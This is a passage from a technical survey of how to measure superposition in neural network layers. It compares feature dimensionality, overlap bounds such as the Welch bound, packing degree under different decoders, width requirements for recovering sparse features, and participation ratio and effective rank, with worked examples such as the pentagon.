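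In a replication published with the note, Adam Jermyn found the same three regimes, but his models switched to representing features at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. Neither he nor the original team could explain the difference. Jermyn then varied the sparsity and used the largest feature dimensionality in each model to locate the switch. At width 2, the switch came when each feature had appeared about ten times in the training set. The pattern was less clean in wider models.

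The five features of the pentagon had dimensionalities notably below 2/5. Henighan and colleagues attribute this to the other 9,995 features, whose columns are short but whose contributions to the denominator add up. By a rough calculation, even very short columns are enough. If each has norm 0.02 and they point evenly in all directions, their squared projections average 0.0002. Together they add 2 to a denominator of 2.5, which lowers the dimensionality of each pentagon feature from 0.4 to 0.22. The dimensionalities of all 10,000 features still sum to 2, but 0.9 of that total now belongs to features the model has in effect dropped.

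This also makes the average unreliable. Inverting the mean D_i over the pentagon's five features gives 4.5 features per dimension instead of 2.5, and inverting the mean over all 10,000 features gives 5,000. Deleting the short columns before computing D_i brings the result back to 2.5, but requires choosing a cutoff for the norm.

### What dimensionality does not depend on

D_i is computed from W alone, so Shi and colleagues class it as a geometric statistic of the encoder that does not specify a decoder, a reconstruction accuracy or any causal use of the feature.

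The choice of decoder matters even for an antipodal pair, where both features have a dimensionality of 1/2. When only one of them is active, a ReLU readout recovers it exactly, but the correlation with a linear readout does not reflect this. Conversely, D_i is misleading, as are the counts from column norms, when five unit columns all point the same way. Each feature then has a dimensionality of 1/5, and the inverse mean is five features per dimension. D_i is 2/5 both for the pentagon with norms of 0.632, which a linear model could learn from dense features, and for the pentagon that a ReLU model learns from sparse features.

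The formula does not include how often a feature is active either, so frequency can affect D_i only through the weights that training produces. Each feature in an antipodal pair has a D_i of 1/2, however often the two are active together. The layer loses little by storing both if they are rarely active together. But if they are usually active together at similar strengths, their contributions nearly cancel and the layer keeps only the difference.

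A feature can have a dimensionality of 1 and still have no effect on the network's output. This happens if the weights applied to the layer's activations are orthogonal to w_i. To detect it, one must examine the weights of later layers, or change the activation along w_i and observe the output.

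## Overlap and interference between feature directions

The dimensionality D_i reduces each feature's row of the Gram matrix to a single fraction. Other statistics summarise the overlaps among all the directions at once. These are easy to compute for any list of directions, and more overlap may suggest more superposition.

### Three statistics of the Gram matrix

If all n directions have unit length, each inner product is a cosine. The maximum overlap, which signal processing calls the coherence, is

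μ = max_{i≠j} |w_i·w_j|.

The total squared overlap is

T = Σ_{i≠j} (w_i·w_j)²,

which includes every pair twice, once in each order. The mean squared overlap is q = T/(n(n − 1)). For unit columns, feature i contributes 1/D_i − 1 to the total.

Inner products depend on the columns' lengths as well as the angles between them, so doubling W multiplies T by 16. Dividing each column by its norm removes the effect of length, but it also gives the short columns of dropped features as much weight as the others. We therefore need to exclude columns with norms below a cutoff before computing overlaps.

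### How small the overlaps can be

If n exceeds m, some overlap is unavoidable, and Shi and colleagues give a short derivation of the minimum. The diagonal entries of W^T W are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n. At most m of them are non-zero, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality their squares add up to at least n²/m. The squared eigenvalues have the same sum as the squared entries of the matrix. Subtracting the diagonal's contribution, n, leaves

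T ≥ n²/m − n = n(n − m)/m.

The two sides are equal when the m non-zero eigenvalues are all n/m, or equivalently when WW^T is n/m times the identity matrix. A set of directions with this property is a tight frame.

The pentagon is a tight frame. Its squared overlaps sum to 1.5 in each row and 7.5 in total, which equals the bound of 5 × 3/2.

Dividing the bound by the n(n − 1) ordered pairs gives a bound on the mean:

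q ≥ (n − m)/(m(n − 1)).

The largest squared overlap cannot be below the mean, so

μ ≥ √[(n − m)/(m(n − 1))].

This is the Welch bound, which Lloyd Welch published in 1974. For the pentagon it is √0.375 = 0.61, while the largest absolute cosine between two of the pentagon's directions is 0.81. Reaching the bound would require every pair to have the same absolute cosine, and at most three lines in a plane can have equal angles between them. No other set of five directions in a plane has a lower maximum than the pentagon, because any five lines through the origin include two that are at most 36° apart, and the cosine of 36° is 0.81.

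A severe failure can raise the maximum overlap without changing the total. Suppose we replace the pentagon with three directions 120° apart and two orthogonal ones, then rotate the orthogonal pair until one of its directions coincides with one of the other three. The five directions still form a tight frame, so the total is still 7.5 and every D_i is still 2/5. But two features now share one direction, so the layer stores only their sum, and the maximum overlap rises from 0.81 to 1.

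### Why overlap is a poor count

The lower bound on the mean barely changes once features greatly outnumber dimensions. As n grows, (n − m)/(n − 1) approaches 1, so the bound approaches 1/m. The table shows this for a layer of width 1,000.

| Features per dimension | Number of directions | Smallest possible mean squared overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 0.00050 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.00090 |
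| 100 | 100,000 | 0.00099 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.0010 |

Going from ten features per dimension to a thousand raises the minimum by only 11%. We could solve for n by assuming the directions form a tight frame, which gives n = m(1 − q)/(1 − mq). But at 100 features per dimension, overestimating q by half a percent would roughly double the estimate of n.

Trained directions need not form a tight frame, and for random directions, n cannot be inferred from q. The expected squared overlap between random directions is 1/m, however many there are. Five hundred random directions in 1,000 dimensions have a mean squared overlap of about 0.001, slightly above the minimum for a million directions, even though 500 directions could all be orthogonal. In their slides for *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu and colleagues also compare random vectors with equiangular tight frames, which reach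 the Welch bound. When n is much larger than m, both have a mean squared overlap of about 1/m.

The maximum does keep growing as directions are added, but slowly. For random directions we can calculate a typical value without a simulation. The squared cosine between two random unit vectors follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (m − 1)/2. Let F(t) be the resulting probability that the absolute cosine is at most t. If we treat the n − 1 cosines between one direction and the others as independent, the expected largest is

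∫₀¹ (1 − F(t)^(n−1)) dt,

or roughly √(2 ln n / m) when n is large. This averages each direction's own worst overlap, so it is lower than μ, the worst overlap in the whole set.

| Random directions | Width | Directions per dimension | Typical largest overlap of one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 768 | 1.3 | 0.12 |
| 100,000 | 768 | 130 | 0.16 |
| 10 million | 768 | 13,000 | 0.19 |
| 1 billion | 2,048 | 490,000 | 0.14 |
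| 10 trillion | 8,192 | 1.2 billion | 0.08 |

At a fixed width, multiplying the number of directions by 100 raises the overlap only from 0.16 to 0.19. Width matters far more. Ten trillion directions in 8,192 dimensions overlap less than a thousand directions in 768, even though there are about a billion times as many directions per dimension. Of these cases, the layer with the most features per dimension has the least overlap.

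The largest overlap also depends on how the directions are arranged. Coding theory gives sets of 525,312 directions in 1,024 dimensions with no absolute cosine above 1/32 (about 0.031). With the same number of random directions, a typical direction's largest overlap is about 0.15. A low maximum can therefore come from having few directions, a wide layer, or a good arrangement.

The exponential number of nearly orthogonal directions is compatible with the 1/m limit because the two results describe different quantities. Solving √(2 ln n / m) = ε for n gives e^(mε²/2), the number of random directions that fit at a fixed tolerance ε. The 1/m limit describes how the average squared overlap falls with width when n is already much larger than m. Liu and colleagues reconcile the two results in the same way.

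### From overlap to interference

Overlap depends only on the feature directions, but interference in a network also depends on how often features are active, which ones are active together, and how later layers use them.

Shi and colleagues consider a special case in which features are independent, with mean zero and equal variance σ², and a linear readout estimates each one by w_i·h. With unit columns, the expected squared error summed over all features is Tσ², where T is the total squared overlap. For the pentagon this is 7.5σ², more than the 5σ² error from guessing zero for every feature. Multiplying each readout by 2/5 lowers the error to 3σ², the minimum for any linear readout from two dimensions. In any unit-norm tight frame, the unscaled readout has n/m times the error of the best linear one, even though the feature directions and their overlaps are the same for both.

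A nonlinear readout can do much better if features are sparse. In the pentagon, when only one feature is active, with value 1, adding a bias of −0.309 and then applying a ReLU removes all its interference with the other features. Dividing the result by 0.691 restores the active feature to 1. The squared overlap counts positive and negative inner products alike, although the ReLU would remove the interference from the negative ones even without a bias. These negative inner products make up 87% of the pentagon's total squared overlap of 7.5.

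With this readout, errors on features that are either 0 or 1 can occur only when at least two features are active at once. If each of the five is independently active on 1% of inputs, two or more are active together on about 0.1% of inputs. If each is active half the time, that rises to 81%. The total overlap is 7.5 in both cases. A linear readout does not get the same relative benefit from sparsity, because making every feature rarer by the same proportion reduces each feature's variance and the variance of the interference by the same factor.

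Unequal activity changes even the linear case. For independent features, the variance of the interference at feature i is

Σ_{j≠i} (w_i·w_j)² Var(f_j),

so an overlap with a feature that hardly varies contributes almost nothing. The mean squared overlap gives this pair as much weight as a pair of highly variable features. A usage-weighted sum would be closer to what the readout experiences, but it would no longer be a property of the weights alone.

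The variance of the interference also depends on correlations between features, even when the angles between their directions are fixed. In the pentagon, features 1 and 2 have inner products of 0.309 and −0.809 with feature 0. With variance 1 each, they add 0.75 to the variance of the interference at feature 0 if they are independent. They add only 0.25 if they always take the same value, because their contributions partly cancel, and 1.25 if they always take opposite values.

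The maximum overlap μ bounds the interference without requiring these statistics. If at most k features are active and their values lie between −1 and 1, the interference at any readout is at most kμ. When n ≥ 2m, the Welch bound puts μ at 1/√(2m) or higher, so keeping kμ below ε requires a width of at least k²/(2ε²). For 50 active features and a tolerance of 0.1, the required width is 125,000. Shi and colleagues stress that this limits what can be guaranteed from coherence. A narrower layer may still allow accurate recovery, since interference terms rarely all have the largest possible size and the same sign.

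### Token directions in language models

Liu and colleagues used column norms and overlaps together to argue that language models use superposition heavily. They mainly wanted to explain why a model's loss falls as a power of its width, and they began with a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model where some features occur more often than others. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a training term that shrinks the weights. Reversing its sign makes the weights grow, which tends to make the model keep more features.

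Liu and colleagues measure the fraction of features with column norms above 1/2. To interpret this fraction, one must compare it with m/n, the number of dimensions divided by the number of features, which is the largest fraction of features that could have orthogonal directions. A model can represent half of six features in three dimensions without overlap, but representing half of 1,000 features in 50 dimensions means ten represented features per dimension. Liu and colleagues use the term "strong superposition" for the regime in which the model represents essentially all features.

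The two regimes lead to different scaling laws. Without superposition, the model stores the m most frequent features, and its loss comes from the features it doesn't store. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1, the loss falls as m^(−(α−1)). Under strong superposition, the loss comes mainly from overlaps and falls roughly as 1/m, and the exact frequency distribution matters little as long as it is fairly flat.

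For steep distributions, the directions are no longer evenly spread and the exponent approaches 2(α − 1). In their slides, Liu and colleagues tentatively relate this to a loss from features ranked beyond m²/2, which is close to m(m + 1)/2, the upper limit on the number of lines in m dimensions that can all meet at the same angle.

To apply this picture to language models, Liu and colleagues needed a list of features with known directions. They used tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. A language model's output head has one vector for each token, and the token's score is the inner product of that vector with the final activation vector. They treated each token as a feature and its vector as a column of W, which they call a "naive mapping".

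"Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling" examines four families of open models, GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and Qwen. From the norms and overlaps of the token vectors, it concludes that the models' output heads are in strong superposition, with squared overlaps that shrink roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. The paper also measures the models' losses on text from WikiText, C4, the Pile and BookCorpus, and fits a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, against a predicted value of 1. Token frequencies follow a power law with an exponent α close to 1, which is in the range where the toy model predicts that loss falls as 1/m. A separate fit with one term for width and another for depth gives a width exponent of 0.98.

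The label "strong" makes the result sound more informative about superposition than it is. The smallest GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions, so it has 65 token directions per dimension. The largest has the same vocabulary and 1,600 dimensions, so it has 31 per dimension. These ratios follow from the vocabulary and width that the designers chose before training. Training could lower the number of token directions only by shrinking some token vectors towards zero.

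The overlaps add little information beyond this count. For these two models, the smallest possible mean squared overlap is about 1.5% and 3% below 1/m. Random token vectors of equal length would also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, and all of them would count as represented if they were long enough. A match with 1/m therefore shows that the directions are well spread, but not that training spread them or that later computation can separate them. A value far above 1/m would be more informative because it would show that the vectors cluster or share a common component.

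A component shared by all token vectors may have no effect on the model's predictions. The softmax that turns the head's scores into probabilities gives the same result if every score changes by the same amount. If the head has its own weights, adding one fixed vector to every token vector therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it can greatly increase the measured overlap. For random unit token vectors in a 768-dimensional head, adding a vector of length 1 raises the typical cosine between two token vectors from about 0 to about 0.5, and the mean squared overlap from 0.0013 to about 0.25. The angles also depend on the choice of inner product.

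The loss exponent is independent evidence, but it is not specific to superposition. Liu and colleagues note that a 1/m law also arises in the opposite situation, when many neurons serve one task and their errors average out. They suggest that language models would be in strong superposition because features are sparse in language and the softmax is good at suppressing errors, but they leave the question open. Shi and colleagues accept the measurements as support for a particular reading of the output head, but not as evidence of what drives the loss in the rest of the network. The final activation vector may also carry properties of the text that correspond to no single token, such as its language or tone, which a count of token vectors omits.

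## How many features can be read back per dimension

Column norms and overlaps depend only on W, while recovery also depends on the inputs and the decoder. Shi and colleagues propose a measure that includes all three. Fix a distribution of feature values, a tolerance ε and a class Ψ of decoders. The packing degree of W is

κ_ε(W; Ψ) = |F| / m,

where F is the largest set of features that meets both conditions of Prieto and colleagues' definition, overlap and recoverability, at tolerance ε with a decoder from Ψ. If no set qualifies, the packing degree is 0.

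Shi and colleagues distinguish four classes of decoder: affine maps (a matrix plus a constant), affine maps followed by a fixed nonlinearity such as a ReLU, sparse optimisation, and all possible decoders. For affine maps, we can find F without searching over sets, because we can fit each feature's readout separately. We keep the features whose best R² passes the threshold, then discard any that overlap none of the others.

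A packing degree above 1 means that the layer has more readable features than dimensions. Values of 1 or less are harder to interpret because the overlap condition excludes readable features that overlap no others. Two orthogonal features in a plane are both perfectly readable, but their packing degree is 0. If we add a third dimension to the pentagon, with a sixth feature along it, six features are readable when inputs are sparse, but the packing degree is 5/3 because the sixth overlaps none of the others.

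### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, in which a layer with a single dimension stores two independent features. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The layer stores them along +1 and −1, so the activation is h = f_1 − f_2.

The decoder (ReLU(h), ReLU(−h)) is exact when neither feature or only one is active. When both are active, h is 0 and the decoder misses both. This happens with probability p², so each feature has an expected squared error of p². Dividing by the feature's variance, p(1 − p), gives

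R² = 1 − p/(1 − p),

which approaches 1 as the features become sparse. At p = 0.01 it is 0.99.

The best affine decoder's R² equals the squared correlation between f_1 and h. Since h contains f_1 and an independent feature of the same variance, R² is 1/2 for every p.

At a tolerance of 0.1, the packing degree is therefore 2 with a ReLU decoder, provided p is at most 1/11, and 0 with an affine decoder, even though the weights and inputs are the same. So a poor score from a linear probe (a linear readout fitted to predict a feature) is weak evidence that the layer does not store the feature.

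### The pentagon under three decoders

With independent features of equal variance, the best linear readout of the pentagon has an R² of 0.4 for each feature, equal to that feature's leverage score. The linear packing degree is therefore 0 at any tolerance below 0.6 and 2.5 at 0.6. For any arrangement of directions, the leverage scores add up to at most m, so at most m/(1 − ε) uncorrelated features can be read back within a tolerance of ε. The linear packing degree therefore cannot exceed 1/(1 − ε), which is 1.11 at a tolerance of 0.1.

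This limit does not apply to nonlinear decoders. The table gives the R² per feature when the pentagon's features are independent and either 0 or 1. The ReLU readout is the earlier one with a bias of −0.309, rescaled to recover a feature exactly when it is active alone. The lookup table returns the best guess for each possible activation vector.

| Probability that each feature is active | Best linear readout | ReLU readout | Lookup table |
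|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.97 | above 0.9999 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.9999 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | −0.21 | 0.94 |

At a tolerance of 0.1, this ReLU readout gives a packing degree of 2.5 as long as each feature is active on less than about 4% of inputs. A ReLU readout fitted to denser inputs could do somewhat better. The lookup table passes even when each feature is active on half of inputs, because only two of the 32 patterns (all five features active and none active) share an activation vector.

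The lookup table benefits from the features being binary, but sparse continuous features can also be recovered. Suppose that each feature is active with probability p and, when active, uniform between 0 and 1. If only one is active, h lies exactly on one of five rays from the origin, and its position on the ray gives the feature's value. A decoder that reads h correctly when it lies on a ray and outputs zeros otherwise has an R² of 0.96 at p = 0.01, which approaches 1 as p falls. But this decoder needs exact arithmetic, because even the slightest noise would push h off the ray.

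With unlimited precision, allowing any decoder is too permissive to be useful, because a single dimension with W = (1, 2, 4, 8, …) can store any number of binary features as the binary digits of one number. All the columns overlap, but a lookup table recovers every feature, so the packing degree is n. Shi and colleagues give a counting bound for finite precision. If each coordinate lies between −R and R and we can distinguish values only when they are δ apart, there are at most (1 + 2R/δ)^m distinguishable vectors in m dimensions. With 256 levels per coordinate, a layer can hold at most eight independent binary features per dimension if every pattern must be recoverable.

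Correlations between features can also raise the linear packing degree. Let a be a random vector in the plane with two independent coordinates, and define the pentagon's five feature values as f_k = w_k·a. The activation vector is then h = WW^T a = 2.5a, so the readout w_k·h/2.5 returns every feature exactly. The packing degree is now 2.5 for linear decoders at any tolerance, although the five features depend on only two independent numbers. Prieto and colleagues use the term "linear superposition" for features that overlap but can still be recovered by a linear decoder. They show that a linear autoencoder recovers features perfectly whenever their covariance matrix has rank at most m.

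They also trained autoencoders on 12 features whose correlations formed a cycle. At widths below 6, the ReLU model arranged the features in a circle, as the linear model did. From 6 to 10, it stored them as antipodal pairs instead, which rely on the ReLU to remove interference. So the class of decoder that suits a layer can change with its width, even when the data is fixed.

### Whether overlap improves reconstruction

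A high packing degree does not mean that the layer gains anything from overlap. To measure the gain, Shi and colleagues define the superposition benefit. Let R*(W) be the lowest expected squared error, summed over all features, that any decoder in Ψ can reach. The benefit is

S(W) = min_{W′} R*(W′) − R*(W),

where W′ ranges over matrices of the same shape whose non-zero columns are mutually orthogonal. Such a matrix can store at most m features, and the decoder has to guess the rest.

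For two binary features in one dimension, the best orthogonal code stores one feature and guesses the mean of the other, with an error of p(1 − p). The code with directions +1 and −1 leaves uncertainty only at h = 0, where the best guess for each feature is its probability of being active given that h = 0. With unrestricted decoders, the benefit works out as

S = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)² / (1 − 2p(1 − p)).

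The benefit is positive unless p is 1/2. At p = 0.4 it is 0.018, so overlap lowers the total error. But each feature's R² is only 0.54, so neither is readable at a tolerance of 0.1, and the packing degree at that tolerance is 0. Shi and colleagues warn against using the simpler difference p − 2p², which compares the ReLU decoder with an orthogonal code that always guesses 0 for the dropped feature. At p = 0.4 this difference is 0.08, more than four times the benefit.

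The correlated pentagon has the opposite combination. Its linear packing degree is 2.5, but its benefit is 0 because an orthogonal code needs to store only f_0 and f_1, and a linear decoder can compute the other three features from those two.

Linear decoders never yield a positive benefit for uncorrelated features of equal variance σ². Shi and colleagues prove that every linear readout leaves a total error of at least (n − m)σ², which storing m features orthogonally already attains. The independent pentagon and a pair of orthogonal features both leave 3σ² unexplained, but the pentagon spreads that error over five features instead of concentrating it on three.

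### How wide a layer must be

A related line of work asks how many dimensions a given kind of decoder needs when the feature directions can be chosen freely. Suppose at most k of n features are active on any input, with values between −1 and 1. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, require one linear map to recover every feature on every such input with an error below ε. Up to constant factors,

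- a width of k² log n / ε² is enough;
- for a fixed ε, a width of (k²/log k) log(n/k) is necessary.

The sufficient width comes from random directions whose largest overlap is below ε/k, which keeps the interference from k active features below ε.

The lower bound must also cover decoders whose readout directions differ from the feature directions. Garg and colleagues show that in a layer that is too narrow, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. A theorem about graphs then implies that some readout picks up interference above ε/k from each of at least 2k features. At least k of these interfere with the same sign, so activating those k together produces an error above ε. The argument requires ε to exceed √(5k³/n), which is a mild restriction when k is of order log n, as they intend.

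Adding a bias and a monotonically increasing activation function, such as a sigmoid, does not avoid the nearly quadratic growth if the task is to decide which binary features are active. If the activated output separates active from inactive cases, some threshold on the linear readout does too. This is consistent with the ReLU working for two features in one dimension, where a threshold on h already identifies a lone active feature and the ReLU raises R² by removing the errors in the values.

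Requiring success on every input is what makes the growth nearly quadratic. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, instead fixes the active features, draws the directions at random, and asks for a small error with high probability. Without noise, a width of

m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

keeps every error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million features with 50 active, an error tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this is about 7,600 dimensions. The constants in Garg and colleagues' random construction give about 550,000 for the same n, k and ε.

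An error below 0.5 is much easier to achieve than a high R². If 50 of a million binary features are active at random, each has a variance of only 0.00005, and the best linear readout from 7,600 dimensions has an average R² below 1%. Yet rounding the readout w_i·h to 0 or 1 recovers every feature correctly on nearly all inputs, because the interference is small compared with 1 but large compared with the variance. At an R² tolerance of 0.1, the packing degree is therefore at most about 1.1 for linear decoders and about 130 once we allow a threshold. Two claims that features are "linearly readable" can imply packing degrees this far apart if one uses absolute error and the other explained variance.

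Sparse optimisation can succeed on every input with a width proportional to k log(n/k). Basis pursuit, the standard example, finds the f′ with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfies Wf′ = h. It recovers every f with at most k non-zero entries exactly if W satisfies restricted isometry, which means that ||Wv||² is within a fraction δ of ||v||² for every v with at most 2k non-zero entries, with δ below √2 − 1 (about 0.41). Suitable random matrices satisfy this condition with high probability.

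The pentagon violates the condition even for k = 1, since two directions at 144° give a δ of 0.81. Basis pursuit still recovers a single active feature, so the condition is not necessary for recovery. But it can fail with two active features. When features 0 and 1 are both 1, the activation vector also equals −1.618w_3, and basis pursuit returns this wrong answer because its L1 norm is 1.618, while the correct answer's is 2.

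These widths describe what a well-chosen W could support, not what a trained W does support. Solving them for n also gives answers that vary enormously with the number of active features. At a width of 4,096 and an error tolerance of 0.5, the constants in Garg and colleagues' construction guarantee about 9 million features if four are active at once, about 28,000 if five are, and only 13 if ten are, even though 4,096 would fit orthogonally.

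Ivanitskiy and colleagues come closer to a test of a particular matrix. For independent binary features and the toy model's ReLU readout, they prove that recovery succeeds with high probability if activity stays below a limit computed from the column norms, the largest overlap and the largest singular value of W. For unit-norm tight frames with low enough overlap, the average number of active features can be somewhat below m/log n, compared with about √m in their worst-case results. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For the pentagon, the limit is negative, so the theorem gives no guarantee, even though the ReLU readout works well on sparse inputs.

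### Applying the measure to a trained network

Random directions may also be a poor guide to the directions SAEs find. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) examined 40 released matrices, made up of 24 SAE decoders and 16 output matrices from the feed-forward layers of a hybrid model. For each, they calculated how many features must be active before some feature becomes unrecoverable by any affine rule. All 40 reached that point 4 to 40 active features earlier than a random matrix of the same shape. The least interference any linear readout could achieve was 0.6% to 20% above the theoretical minimum, compared with at most 0.05% for random matrices.

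Borobia and colleagues compared SAEs trained on ten layers of a real model with SAEs trained by the same recipe on a randomly initialised copy. The SAEs trained on random weights had only 0.4% to 0.7% excess interference, so most of the excess in the real ones reflects what the model had learned. The sparsity limit is a worst case for a single feature, and Borobia and colleagues do not claim that features fail this early in typical use. The result is also not a packing degree, because they used no activations and so had no distribution of feature values.

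Calculating a packing degree for a language model requires directions, feature values, an input distribution, a tolerance and a decoder class. Taking the directions and values from an SAE makes the test circular, because each latent of a standard SAE is an affine function of h followed by a ReLU, so the encoder recovers every latent with an R² of exactly 1. If every latent is active on some inputs and overlaps another, the packing degree is K/m, a ratio the researcher chose before training the SAE. Decoding from the SAE's reconstruction Dz instead of h avoids the circularity, but the result then describes the SAE rather than the layer.

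Labels from outside the network, such as whether a text is in French, make the test meaningful but limit the count to the properties someone thought to label. With 100 labels and a width of 4,000, the packing degree cannot exceed 0.025. The result also depends on the choice of texts. In a collection of French novels, the French label never varies, so its R² is undefined.

The appropriate decoder class depends on what later layers can compute. A linear map followed by a nonlinearity is a natural choice because a neuron in the next layer can implement one such readout. But Garg and colleagues point out that a layer has only as many of these readouts as it has neurons, so it cannot extract an exponential number of features one by one. Vompa argues, however, that standard SAEs read features in a single step, while transformers can perform iterative sparse recovery. A model could then use features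 packed too densely for an SAE to find, though trained transformers may not actually implement such algorithms.

Even a feature that passes every test may play no part in the model's computation. Hänni and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, proved that suitable random one-layer networks make the logical AND of every pair of sparse binary inputs linearly readable, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√m. These networks are untrained and no later layer uses the ANDs, but a count of readable features would include every one.

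## Participation ratio and effective rank of activations

Measuring overlap, dimensionality or recovery requires a list of features, which nobody has for a language model. But we can collect activation vectors by running the model on many inputs and recording a layer's outputs. The covariance matrix C of these vectors is an m-by-m table of how the neurons vary together. Its eigenvalues λ_1, …, λ_m are the variances along m perpendicular directions, the principal components. The participation ratio and the effective rank both turn these variances into an effective number of dimensions.

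### Two summaries of a spectrum

The participation ratio of the covariance eigenvalues is

(Σ_k λ_k)² / Σ_k λ_k² = tr(C)² / tr(C²).

Guo and colleagues apply the same formula to squared column norms. Here the formula's inputs are the variances of the activations, so the two results can differ widely for the same network.

The participation ratio is common in neuroscience. Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (*A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, 2017) applied it to recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of two monkeys reaching for targets. The participation ratio was 7.1 for the activity of 109 neurons in one monkey and 4.6 for 42 neurons in the other.

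Effective rank comes from signal processing, where one sometimes wants to adjust parameters until a matrix loses rank. Rank is an integer, so standard numerical optimisation cannot minimise it. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a continuous substitute. Divide each singular value σ_k of a matrix by their sum to get shares p_k, and take the exponential of the shares' entropy:

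erank = exp(−Σ_k p_k ln p_k).

For activations, the result depends on which matrix we use. Let X be the matrix whose columns are the recorded activation vectors, with the mean subtracted. The singular values of C are the variances λ_k, while those of X are proportional to their square roots. A spectrum of 4, 1, 1 can therefore give several answers:

| Measure | If 4, 1, 1 are variances | If 4, 1, 1 are singular values of X |
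|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio of the variances | 2 | 1.26 |
| Effective rank of C | 2.38 | 1.53 |
| Effective rank of X | 2.83 | 2.38 |

In the first column, for example, the participation ratio is 6²/(16 + 1 + 1) = 2. In general, as in each column, the participation ratio never exceeds the effective rank of C, which never exceeds that of X, because squaring the singular values gives the largest ones more weight.

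Roy and Vetterli's interpretation of the effective rank supports computing it from C rather than X. It rests on a theorem by Campbell about approximating products of R independent random vectors. Describing such a product exactly takes m^R coefficients, but as R grows, K coefficients are enough to make the relative error vanish, where K^(1/R) approaches the exponential of the entropy of the variance shares. In this sense, the effective rank of C is the number of significant dimensions per activation vector. Applied to X, the same argument would describe vectors whose variances are the square roots of the actual variances.

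### Neither measure can exceed the width

The participation ratio never exceeds the number of non-zero eigenvalues of C, which is the rank of C and is at most m. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a "softer" lower bound on the rank. The effective rank also never exceeds the rank, since the entropy of r shares is at most ln r. Both measures equal the rank only when all the non-zero eigenvalues are equal.

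The number of features does not enter this argument. If h = Wf, then C = W Cov(f) W^T, which is an m-by-m matrix however many columns W has. For the pentagon with independent features of variance σ²,

C = σ² WW^T = 2.5σ² I.

Both eigenvalues of the covariance matrix C are 2.5σ², so the participation ratio and the effective rank are both 2, even though the layer represents five features. Two independent features along orthogonal axes, each with variance 2.5σ², produce the same C, so no function of C can distinguish the two layers. Dividing either measure by m gives at most 1, whatever the degree of superposition.

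### A low score has several explanations

A score well below m also does not mean that the layer has few features. The table lists five ways a layer of width three can have a participation ratio of 2.

| What the layer stores | Features | Eigenvalues of C, up to scale |
|---|---|---|
| Independent features of equal variance, orthogonal directions | 2 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Independent features with variances 4, 1 and 1, orthogonal directions | 3 | 4, 1, 1 |
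| Features of equal variance, each pair with correlation 0.5, orthogonal directions | 3 | 4, 1, 1 |
| Independent features of equal variance, directions 60° apart | 3 | 4, 1, 1 |
| The pentagon, with independent features of equal variance | 5 | 1, 1, 0 |

The effective rank of C is 2 for the spectrum 1, 1, 0 and 2.38 for 4, 1, 1, so it distinguishes these two spectra, but it does not distinguish the cases that share a spectrum. Del Giudice's (2020) tutorial defines effective dimensionality as an equivalent number of orthogonal dimensions with equal variance. Correlations and unequal variances both reduce that number without removing any variable.

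Roy and Vetterli show how much correlation can reduce effective rank, using a 4-by-4 matrix whose rows are shifted copies of (1, ρ, ρ², ρ). At ρ = 0, its rank and effective rank are both 4. At ρ = 0.8, the rank is still 4, but the effective rank is 1.92.

Adding a feature can lower the participation ratio. Two orthogonal features with variance 1 have a participation ratio of 2, and adding a third orthogonal feature with variance 10 lowers it to 12²/102 = 1.41. Sparse features are especially easy to miss because they have little variance. Suppose a layer stores 100 independent binary features along orthogonal unit directions, where one is active on half of inputs and the other 99 are each active on one input in a thousand. The participation ratio is 1.9.

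The inputs impose a limit of their own. Gao and colleagues wanted to know why 109 neurons had only about seven dimensions, and derived a second upper bound from the experiment. A reach lasted about 600 milliseconds, and the first monkey's activity took about 126 milliseconds to change appreciably. The targets lay around a circle, and the activity changed appreciably only over about 1.82 radians. With the constant that Gao and colleagues derive, these figures allow at most

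4 × (600/126) × (1/1.82) = 10.5

dimensions, however many neurons one records. The bound for the second monkey was 8.6. In slices of the data taken at one reach angle or at one moment, discarding up to two thirds of the first monkey's neurons left the dimensionality largely unchanged. Gao and colleagues conclude that a richer task would raise the score and more neurons would not. For a finite set of P distinct stimuli, the bound is simply P. A language model's layer will likewise score low on a narrow set of prompts, even if it represents many features that those prompts never activate.

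### Intrinsic dimension of curved data

Covariance describes the linear directions along which activations vary, but the activations might lie on a curved surface that needs fewer coordinates. For example, suppose h traces the closed curve (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, …, cos 5θ, sin 5θ), with θ uniform on [0, 2π). The participation ratio is 10, but the intrinsic dimension is 1 because θ alone determines h.

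Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018, *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*) estimated an intrinsic dimension of 19 for a ResNet's 512-number image representation. To check the estimate, they trained a second network to compress the representation to 19 numbers. Accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell only from 83.4% to 77.0%. There are many more than 19 classes, and the 19 numbers still distinguished most of them, so intrinsic dimension is a poor guide to how many properties one can read from a representation.

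Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations across the layers of trained image classifiers. The estimate was orders of magnitude smaller than the number of neurons. It rose and then fell with depth, and its value in the last hidden layer predicted test accuracy. Untrained networks and networks trained on random labels did not show these patterns.

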